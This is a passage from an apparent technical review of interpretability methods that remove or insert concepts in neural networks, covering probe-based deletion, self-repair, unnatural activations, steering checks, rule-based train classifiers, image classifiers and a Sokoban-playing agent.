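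Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task, four times each, and deleted the direction found by a linear probe. In 58 of the 60 networks, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. In the bracket task, the deletion reduced the networks' accuracy by up to about a third, even though the number of open brackets was as readable as before. In the parity and permutation tasks, it reduced their accuracy by at most 4.9 percent.

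If deleting a probe's direction removes only one copy of a concept, the effect on accuracy doesn't show whether the network needs the concept. Suppose a layer stores the concept *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses only the first unit. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second unit without any loss. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the first unit and doesn't change if they read the second. In both cases the layer still contains *y*, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network can do its task without *y*.

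The collapse does show that the later layers were reading the first unit. The example depends on the probe ignoring the second unit. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would use both units equally, and deleting its direction would remove *y* completely.

To remove the concept more thoroughly, Jiang used INLP, which deletes one probe direction after another. Deleting many directions can itself do harm, so Jiang also deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Jiang measured damage as the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that was lost. If chance is 50 percent, a fall from 100 to 60 percent counts as 0.8. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task for parity and permutations, INLP's average damage was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.039 for the random subspaces, even though deleting a single direction had made the same representations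 look almost irrelevant.

Jiang repeated the test on two larger pretrained models, fine-tuned for the parity task. Pythia-160M, a transformer, lost 0.71 of its relative accuracy, and Mamba-130M, which updates a running state instead of using attention, lost 0.89. Removing random subspaces lowered relative accuracy by 0.024 and 0.013. These averages come from four training runs per model, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The removal was also incomplete, since new probes still scored 54 and 64 percent, where chance was 50. In the bracket task, removing random subspaces lowered Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.418, so the loss of 0.918 from INLP is harder to interpret.

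These models had to output the parity of the string so far, and Jiang removed parity in the last few layers, where the answer should be forming, so it is not very surprising that they needed it. The result shows that deleting a single direction can miss a concept the network depends on, but it is little evidence of how often networks depend on concepts that aren't their output. For a yes-or-no concept such as parity, LEACE would be a cleaner test than INLP, because it removes everything a linear probe can use while deleting only one dimension.

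INLP removed parity from one layer of a small, four-layer Mamba network in 23 steps. A new probe then scored 51.4 percent, but the network still solved the task. This is good evidence that the network did not need parity at that layer in a form that a linear probe could read.

In the refit test, the new probe needs examples in which the concept doesn't coincide with something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that a refitted probe and a fixed one were both perfect on validation data, but on the same new trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. The probe and the edit must also use the same activations. Jiang points out that software for Mamba returns the residual stream in two parts, so it is easy to probe one quantity and edit another without noticing.

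### Ruling out general damage

A random subspace is a fairly weak control because it may contain little that the network uses. Deleting it removes the right number of dimensions, but perhaps much less of the variation in the activations. Jiang therefore also tested single random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Deleting these lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004, so the amount of variation deleted does not by itself explain the damage from deleting the probe's direction.

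One can also compare the intervention with others that do similar damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied which attention heads become more important after one removes the three that normally do a task. It searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage and shift in output. Removing these sets did not make the same backup heads more important, so the effect depended on which heads were missing and not just on how badly the network performed.

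Another control is to test the same edit on an unrelated task. If removing "has a passenger car" also ruins the network's ability to recognise trains that have nothing to do with passenger cars, the edit has probably damaged the layer in general. This test takes little extra work, and it detects harm to concepts that have no trained validation probe.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing part of a network often does less harm than that part's own contribution would suggest, because later parts change what they do. Researchers call this self-repair. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found it outside language models, in networks that make predictions from tables of data. Performance dropped right after a skipped layer and recovered over the following ones. One of these networks, TabPFN(2.5), typically did not recover when an early layer was skipped.

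*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that self-repair occurs because some later units always counteract an earlier signal and stop doing so when that signal is removed. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network has backup units that switch on only when something is removed.

They asked four language models whether short statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the value of these neurons between the one for a statement and the one for its opposite. They call the setting a dose, *λ*, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway and −1 is the opposite statement's value. Then they measured how much a later unit *r* contributed to the correct answer at each dose, and fitted

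*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*

The contributions changed roughly in a straight line with the strength of the signal. A backup mechanism would have contributed a constant amount until the signal became weak, then suddenly more. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning the unit opposes the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others reasonably well, with *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The researchers had chosen directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of opposing units may differ elsewhere.

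Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the correct answer, and a later unit responds by subtracting 1. If we remove the neuron's signal, the later unit stops subtracting, and the score falls by 4 instead of 5. In this example, 4 is a fair measure of how much the answer depends on the signal, although it understates what the neuron contributes directly. A true backup, which takes over the neuron's role when the signal is removed, would be more of a problem, because the network could then seem not to need a concept that it normally uses.

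Ahmad and colleagues also show why two ablations of the same neuron can give different results. Setting the neuron to zero or to its average applies a dose that depends on the prompt, so it may halve the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another.

To check whether self-repair is hiding an effect, one can estimate the network's answer immediately after the edit and compare it with the final answer, as *Is One Layer Enough?* does. One can also remove the suspected backups together with the original components, or remove the concept again at every later layer. Part of the recovery may come from normalisation, which rescales the activations and so can enlarge whatever an ablation leaves behind. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held this rescaling fixed, the backup heads were easier to identify, with an AUROC of 0.983 instead of 0.941, so rescaling had not created them.

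### Edits that succeed through an unused pathway

An insertion can produce the right answer by a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network turns a number *x* into three hidden activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), then adds twice the second to the third, so it outputs *x*. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could change it but is always 0.

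Let *x* = 1 and suppose we want the network to behave as if *x* were 5. Copying the third activation from a run with *x* = 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Suppose we instead copy the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the edit adds (2, 2, 0) to the original activations (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but this edit produces it by turning a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, into activation of the second unit, which is normally inactive.

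Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Its answer depends on the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for this order in a fully connected layer that earlier research had judged unimportant for the task. Copying the component along this direction from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, but copying the whole layer's activations slightly increased it.

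To check a direction, the researchers delete the part of it that the next set of weights ignores, then repeat the experiment. In the layer they tested, the weights ignore at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, and the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. For a residual stream direction that they consider genuine, the effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. An effect over 100 percent means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

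Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a correct direction. They apply it to the third unit of the small network. Deleting the part that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, rescaling the vector to length 1, as the copying formula requires, gives 5. Rescaling what remains of the misleading direction also gives 5, because a network with a single output number is sensitive to only one direction, so this example is too small for the check to separate good directions from bad ones.

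Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experimental evidence is stronger. The suspicious direction in GPT-2 flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, compared with about 70 percent for the residual stream in their replication. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of half the preference matters even if few answers flip, since several components may share a signal. This is reasonable for one component of a larger mechanism, but it makes the example less alarming. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the directions may not work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting on many examples and testing on new ones.

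Wu and colleagues would call such directions facts about distributed representations, not illusions. When testing a named concept, the label matters less than whether the edit works by activating something that natural inputs don't activate.

### Activations unlike any natural ones

In the small network, checking whether edited activations look natural does not distinguish the correct edit from the misleading one. Natural activations there always have the form (*x*, 0, *x*), so both the correct edit, (1, 0, 5), and the misleading one, (3, 2, 1), are unnatural. The correct edit is harmless because the mismatch is in a unit that the output ignores.

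*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that unnatural activations are hard to avoid. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Copying coordinates from one natural activation to another always gives a natural activation only if the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations in practice after mean-difference edits, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and DAS.

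They call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Which it is can depend on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still invalidate a claim about the next layer. As a partial remedy, they add a term to the DAS training objective that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. For concepts with many values, one can also move activations along the curve that natural activations form, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with weekdays.

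Distance from natural activations is a poor warning sign that an edit worked for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on any of the test prompts and became active only when an edit pushed later layers out of their usual state. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which edits had succeeded because of them. They then tried to identify these edits by their distance to the nearest natural activation, in a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". The AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because the edits that relied on the hidden pathways tended to be closer to natural activations.

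The alternative test restricts each unit in the later layers to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It identified the wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their range. The test is designed to measure something close to this, so the harder case, where every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, is more informative. In that case, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activations instead of single units helped in some cases but not reliably.

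Directions found by optimisation are especially risky. In models with planted pathways of the easily detected kinds, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes in the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on units outside their natural range. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions where the concept should be, it still found edits that worked, and about 30 percent of those in a grammar task depended on out-of-range activity. The problem may therefore be uncommon in practice, but the test would miss pathways that stay within range.

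### Does the network use the inserted state?

A good test of an insertion is whether the network later calculates with the new value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned language models to follow a series of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activations at the point where the model had written it, without changing the text.

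If the edit changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the result usually changed as the rules required, which would not happen if the edit merely favoured a particular answer.

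Shih and colleagues then examined function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They used a Qwen model for putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model for translating English into Spanish. They shuffled the examples in each prompt so that it no longer demonstrated the task, then added the vector at the last token of one layer. For comparison, they copied in the last token's activations from the correctly ordered prompt at that layer and every later one. The table shows the effects of other edits as a share of the effect of this copying.

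| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation, copied at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Other task-related directions, as long as the function vector | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |
| Random direction, as long as the function vector | 0.175 | within the range above |

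At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it did not recreate the activation the model has at that point when it performs the task. The failure of the one-layer copy is weaker evidence, because the later layers could still read the shuffled examples from earlier tokens. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

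The Qwen results also show that a random control can mislead. The function vector had about three times the effect of the random direction, but this effect was not specific to the past tense, because directions of the same length from other sources, including the function vector for a different task, worked at least as well. In Llama, the effect was specific to the task's own vector.

### Transfer between prompts

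If a component stores a concept in a form that the network can reuse, its activations should be transferable to another prompt. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this for attention heads in three language models. In one case, removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 when the task was adding and subtracting clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Information about the task could also be read from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's normal activations while the model read the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage.

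This suggests that the head carries information about which operation later layers should perform. To test this, Quirke copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But in the control, copying from a prompt that called for the *same* operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The activations therefore carried something about the prompt in general, not the instruction to add.

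Another control is to insert activations from a prompt that has the same answer but calls for a different operation. If this works as well as the original edit, that edit may be transferring the answer rather than the operation. Quirke ran the full set of controls in about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations and found no clean transfer of an operation in any of them.

Despite these failures, the models may still have a reusable representation of the operation, possibly in parts other than the tested heads. The method did recover a known function vector, raising success on a comparison task from 27 to 80 percent, but the vector worked only when the prompt left the task open and could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. A small network trained for the purpose gave a clear positive result in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive.

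### A procedure of checks

For a removal:

1. Train a new probe on the edited activations, and include a nonlinear one. If either still reads the concept, the network may be able to as well, and a small effect on its answers means little.
2. Use separately trained probes to check that other concepts are intact.
3. Delete random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and, if possible, similar variance. Also test the edited network on tasks that don't require the concept.
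4. If the effect is small even though the removal was complete, look for compensation. Compare the answer just after the edit with the final one, and repeat the removal at later layers.

For an insertion:

1. On inputs that played no part in choosing the edit, use separate probes to check that the target concept changed and the others didn't.
2. Compare the size of the edit with the natural difference between positive and negative examples. If it is much larger, try it at the natural size.
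3. Try other directions of the same length, including directions for other concepts.
4. Delete the part of the direction that the next weights ignore, and restrict later units to their natural ranges. The effect should survive both.
5. Change something else that should matter, such as the reinforced car in the train example, and check that the answer follows the rule.
6. To claim that the network can reuse the state elsewhere, copy it into different inputs. It should have more effect than activations from inputs that share only the answer or the general context.

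## What have removal and insertion shown about image classifiers?

Researchers were removing units from image classifiers before most of these checks existed. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and switched off its units one at a time. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

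Earlier work had found that units selective for one class matter little to overall accuracy, and had concluded that studying them might be misleading. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding about overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a loss of 50 points on a single class lowers it by only 0.14 points. They found that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class.

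In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau and colleagues set groups of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a similar scene classifier to zero. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy. They then tested how well the network could tell that scene from all the others in new pictures, where chance is 50 percent. For ski resorts, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

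| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units left its accuracy at 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. So the network recognises each kind of scene mainly through a few units, and most other scenes don't depend on them.

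This is weaker evidence about concepts than about units. Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them did, and only then looked up what they respond to. They did not try to remove the concept of snow itself, so other units that respond to snow may have stayed in place.

Removing a concept sometimes leaves a classifier's answer unchanged, while inserting another concept in its place changes it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes edits to the activations for a photograph that a network classified as a driveway with 69 percent confidence. Removing the road did not change the predicted class, but inserting a building in its place changed it to an apartment building, with 22 percent confidence. Removing the building did not change the class either, but inserting an aeroplane there changed it to a runway, with 57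 percent confidence. These answers are sensible, but they concern one picture, and we can judge them only by intuition. A stricter test needs a task whose rules determine the right answer after each edit.

### Trains classified by written rules

The train pictures that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used come with such rules. De Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite (2020), in *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset*, describe 500,000 of these pictures, each showing a locomotive and one to four wagons over a random fragment of a photograph. The trains vary in shape, cargo, position and tilt, and up to a tenth of a train's pixels may be missing. Apart from the rule that a reinforced car (drawn with two lines on each wall) and a passenger car make a war train, three rules matter here:

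- A train is type A if it is a war train or an empty train.
- A train is empty if it has at least one wagon and all its wagons are empty.
- Every wagon is either empty, a passenger car or a freight wagon, and never more than one of these.

The same insertion can therefore have different effects, depending on the rest of the train. Inserting a passenger car should make a train type A if the train has a reinforced car. It should stop an empty train without a reinforced car from being type A, because the train is no longer empty. In any other train, it should not affect whether the train is type A.

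De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used the rules to build four test sets for each concept. They inserted the concept in two sets and its absence in the other two. In each pair, the network's answer should change in one set and stay the same in the other. They made each insertion by setting the concept neurons to their median values. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the network's answer was as expected.

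| Concept | Neurons changed | Concept inserted, answer should stay | Concept inserted, answer should change | Absence inserted, answer should stay | Absence inserted, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 91.0 |
| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 92.0 |
| War train | 11 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

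The edits for each train concept involved only 10 to 40 of the network's roughly two million neurons. With just 60 labelled pictures in total, including those used to choose the neurons, the network gave the expected answer in more than 90 percent of cases. Results stopped improving at around 300 pictures.

The unedited network is about 99 percent accurate, so an edit that did nothing would score nearly 100 percent on the sets in which the answer should stay the same. The sets in which the answer should change are therefore more informative, and the average score on them is 96.6 percent.

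Some concepts are also easier tests than others. Inserting "empty train" or "war train" should always give type A, so an edit that only pushed the output toward type A would score perfectly. Inserting a reinforced car is a better test, because it should produce type A if the train has a passenger car and change nothing if it doesn't. The network's answers met both expectations at least 99 percent of the time. If the first test set includes enough trains that aren't already type A, this is good evidence that the network combines the inserted concept with what the picture shows, as the rule requires.

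The results for inserting the absence of a passenger car are harder to interpret, because a wagon that isn't a passenger car must be empty or carry freight, and the edit doesn't specify which. If a train's other wagons are all empty, the edit could turn it into an empty train, which is type A, or into a train with freight, which is not.

### How the network relates two concepts

The lower scores for passenger cars led de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite to suspect that the network had not connected passenger cars with empty trains. To test this, they trained a probe for each concept, with about 99 percent accuracy, and checked how inserting one concept affected the output of the probe for the other.

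Researchers inserted the concept "empty train" into a network's representations of 1,000 pictures of trains with passenger cars. In 95.6 percent of them, the passenger-car probe switched from "present" to "absent". When they inserted the concept "passenger car" into the representations of 1,000 pictures of empty trains, the empty-train probe switched to "absent" in only 2 percent. They concluded that the network had learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a train with a passenger car isn't empty.

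These facts are logically equivalent, so a person who accepted one would have to accept the other. But activations in this kind of network flow only forward, so an inserted concept can affect only what later layers calculate from it. The 2 percent suggests that the network doesn't use its passenger-car neurons to work out whether a train is empty. It may detect empty wagons directly. Training would not have corrected this, because no picture shows an empty train with a passenger car. The network can therefore be almost perfect on real pictures and still give the wrong answer when somebody inserts the passenger-car concept into its activations for a picture of an empty train.

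The 95.6 percent result is harder to interpret. A neuron with high activation for passenger cars will have low activation for every empty train, so it could count as a concept neuron for both. Inserting "empty train" might then overwrite some of the activations that the passenger-car probe reads, which would switch the probe's output even if the network did not derive one concept from the other. Restricting the probe to neurons that the edit didn't change would settle whether this explains the result.

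Inserting a passenger car failed to change the answer in 7.2 percent of the cases where it should have. If most of these failures involved empty trains, then the insertion almost never works on empty trains, even though it usually works overall.

### Tuning and missing controls

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tuned the cutoff for concept neurons on the same outcome they later measured, which was how often the answers followed the rules, though they used different pictures. A single cutoff per concept leaves little room for overfitting, and the failure on empty trains shows that tuning doesn't guarantee success. Still, tuning this way favours neurons that produce the expected answer, however they produce it. It also requires knowing what answer to expect, which is often what one wants to find out about a network.

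*On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also counted the neurons with an overlap score above a fixed cutoff of 0.9. It found 16 for empty trains, 18 for passenger cars, 21 for reinforced cars and 9 for war trains. The tuned sets in the 2025 study had 14, 21, 18 and 11 neurons respectively. This is somewhat reassuring, because the tuned sets are about as large as those found by simply taking the neurons that separate the examples well.

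I would put more weight on the missing controls.

All four concepts in the train experiments are relevant to type A. The study does not report inserting an irrelevant concept, such as a long wagon, which should have no effect. It also does not report a test that used other neurons in place of the concept neurons.

### Correcting mistakes

Insertion can also help explain a network's errors. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite collected pictures of type A trains that the network had classified as not type A, and used probes to find those in which it had failed to detect a reinforced car. Inserting the reinforced car corrected the classification in 96.1 percent of these pictures. The same test for undetected passenger cars corrected 98.7 percent. This suggests that the network had applied the right rule but failed to detect the car.

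In the main test, inserting a reinforced car rarely changed an answer that should have stayed the same. This makes it less likely that just any push toward type A would have corrected some of these answers. The method is limited in practice because somebody must first know that the answer is wrong.

*Why Fake?* (2026) applies the same idea to deepfake detectors. It adds and removes concepts to test whether the prediction flips and whether this can correct misclassifications. It selects concepts by how sensitive the output is to them, so some flips are expected.

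### Traffic signs and dog faces

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite repeated the four tests on photographs of German traffic signs. The network distinguishes four classes: "road closed", other prohibitory signs, the end of all restrictions and the end of specific restrictions. Inserting a black symbol into a "road closed" sign should turn it into another prohibitory sign, and inserting a black band should turn it into the end of all restrictions. Across the four test sets, the network gave the expected answer in 91.4 to 99.3 percent of cases for the symbol, using 148 neurons, and in 94.7 to 100 percent for the band, using 43. Symbols may have required more neurons because they are so varied.

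The band is a less certain success than these figures suggest. German signs of these kinds have either a black band or a red border, but not both, so neurons that respond to the border would separate the examples just as well. Inserting only a band into a "road closed" sign would produce a sign with both, which belongs to none of the four classes.

For the last test, they used MobileNetV2, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They picked one class at random, the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed. They defined the concept "ridgeback face" with 98 pictures, covered the dogs' faces in the validation pictures, and then inserted the concept through 109 neurons. An answer counts as correct for top-1 accuracy if the right class has the highest score, and for top-5 accuracy if the right class has one of the five highest scores.

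| Pictures of ridgebacks | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 100% |
| Face covered | 36% | 64% |
| Face covered, concept inserted | 64% | 88% |

ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the top-1 figures correspond to 35, 18 and 32 pictures. The insertion corrected 48 percent of a larger set of 329 ridgeback pictures that the network had misclassified.

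The insertion clearly restored something that covering the face had removed, but it may not have been the face. Every positive example shows a ridgeback, so neurons that respond to the breed's coat or ears, or to the breed as a whole, may also have been selected. Inserting the concept into pictures of other dogs would help test this. If the network then classified most of them as ridgebacks, the edit would be closer to inserting the breed than to inserting a face.

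### Choosing between similar classes

A concept can greatly raise a network's score for a class while doing little to distinguish that class from a similar one. Suppose a dog-like snout adds 5 to a network's score for "beagle" and 4.5 to its score for "English foxhound". Removing the snout would lower the beagle score by 5 but change the difference between the two scores by only 0.5.

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) measure how much each concept contributes to the difference between two class scores. An algorithm finds ten concepts for each class by breaking the activations down into sums of directions with non-negative strengths. People then have to work out what each direction stands for, so this does not test a concept named beforehand.

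One of the ten beagle concepts favoured the foxhound. Several others raised the scores for both breeds, so their effects largely cancelled out. When the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with a beagle less often, more of the concepts raised the beagle score with little effect on the ridgeback score. This may help explain why the network finds foxhounds harder to tell from beagles.

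To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues projected out the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This shifted the difference between the two classes' scores in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. For concepts that favour the alternative class, the shift was also larger than from removing the concepts most important to the class overall. They removed the concepts from the network's penultimate layer, and a network of this design computes its class scores as a weighted sum of that layer's features. One can therefore calculate the effect of a removal directly from the weights, so the experiment confirms the ranking but does not test how earlier layers use the concepts.

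### Neurons that respond to an absence

A network can also tell similar classes apart by what is missing from a picture. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the example of an Irish setter, which a network might recognise partly because the picture contains no spaniel snout. They define a neuron as encoding a concept's absence if adding the concept to the picture lowers the neuron's activation.

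Such a neuron needs a negative weight on the concept and something else to activate it. For example, suppose its output is max(0, 3*s* − 2*p*), where *s* is 1 if the picture has setter features and *p* is 1 if it has a spaniel snout. The output is 3 for an ordinary setter and 1 if there is also a spaniel snout. Ordinary attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributes to an activation, would attribute the whole 3 to the setter's features. They cannot highlight the snout's absence, because they only score what is in the picture.

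Hesse and colleagues get around this by calculating attributions for the setter class on pictures of other classes, where a spaniel snout can contribute negatively. They also search for the picture patches that activate a neuron least. They tested these by pasting them into a corner of the 100 pictures that activated the neuron most. In VGG19, an image classifier, the average activation was 2.98 on the original pictures, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the least activating patches.

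The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19's last convolutional layer, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. These proportions are weaker evidence than the size of the effect, because almost any neuron with some negative weights will have a pattern that lowers its activation.

It seems to have only a modest influence on the final answer. For each picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, researchers pasted in the eight patches that least activated its most important channel. The answer changed in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But patches can also add evidence for a class, as a spaniel snout does for a spaniel. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the answer changed in only 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches,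 so most of the effect came from what the patches added.

Absences can still matter in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions using pictures in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A common remedy penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. With this remedy, the network recognised 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17 percent of those with one, because it still treated the patch's absence as evidence of malignancy. Penalising this as well raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43 percent and left it at 88 percent for those without, so much of the dependence on the patch remained.

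Neurons of this kind also complicate removal. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when the picture contains a spaniel snout and 1 otherwise. Setting it to 0, as in the scene experiments, would insert the snout instead of removing it. Setting it to its median value across pictures labelled as having no snout avoids this mistake, because that median is 1.

### Recognising individual gorillas

Concepts can also influence networks that do not choose among classes. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* studies a vision transformer trained to give similar vectors to pictures of the same gorilla. The network identifies a gorilla by finding the nearest matches to its picture in a gallery of known individuals. Its training for this task used no labels for sex or age, but linear probes could read both from its activations, with an AUROC of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age on gorillas that were not in its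 training data. The sex direction was already readable in the general-purpose network that the researchers started with.

The researchers then added the sex direction to a picture's activations and checked which other gorilla the network ranked as most similar. In 24 percent of cases, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4 percent for random directions. Fewer than 1 percent of the edited pictures ended up unusually far from all the others, but nearly all of them did when the direction was added at four times the strength.

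For this test, the researchers excluded all other pictures of the same gorilla from the gallery. The network's representations of these pictures are so close together that steering could not have changed the match if they had been included. The result therefore shows that sex affects which gorillas the network represents as similar, but not that changing it would make the network misidentify a gorilla with other pictures in the gallery. The direction may also include more than sex, because in some pictures of females nursing an infant, the infant contributed to the probe's prediction.

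Steering by age worked less well, even though the probe predicted age almost as accurately. Edits strong enough to have a substantial effect also pushed many pictures far from all the others. The researchers think this is because pictures of gorillas in the same age group form tighter clusters, so an edit strong enough to move a picture out of its cluster often moves it away from every natural picture.

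## What have removal and insertion shown about reinforcement-learning agents?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its policy, the function that turns observations into actions, is often a neural network much like an image classifier. Unlike a classifier's output, an agent's action changes the environment and therefore what the agent observes next.

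Some concepts are about the agent's own future, such as "the agent will push this box left." The current board doesn't show whether this will happen, so an experimenter can label it only after watching the agent finish the game. The labels also depend on the agent's policy, so they go out of date if the agent trains further. Unlike inserting the concept of a passenger car into a classifier, inserting the concept of a future push need not create a misrepresentation, because an agent that acts on the concept makes it true.

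When an edit changes one of an agent's moves, every later observation may be different, so the result of a whole game mixes the edit's direct effect with the consequences of the first changed move. Small effects can also build up. An edit with a 5 percent chance of diverting the agent at each step will divert it at least once in 64 percent of 20-step games.

### Reading plans from a Sokoban agent

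*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for predicting what its actions will do. Guez and colleagues introduced its architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019 and found that such agents behave as if they plan. For example, they solve more levels when given extra time to compute before the first move.

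The agent has three recurrent layers. Each keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board, so each position in the memory corresponds to a position on the board. Before each move, the agent runs through the three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move.

Bush and colleagues defined two concepts for every square:

- Agent approach direction: from which side will the agent next step onto this square?
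- Box push direction: which way will the agent push the next box that leaves this square?

The answer for each square can be up, down, left, right or never. A one-square probe predicts it from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square, so with five possible answers the probe has only 160 weights. The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others.

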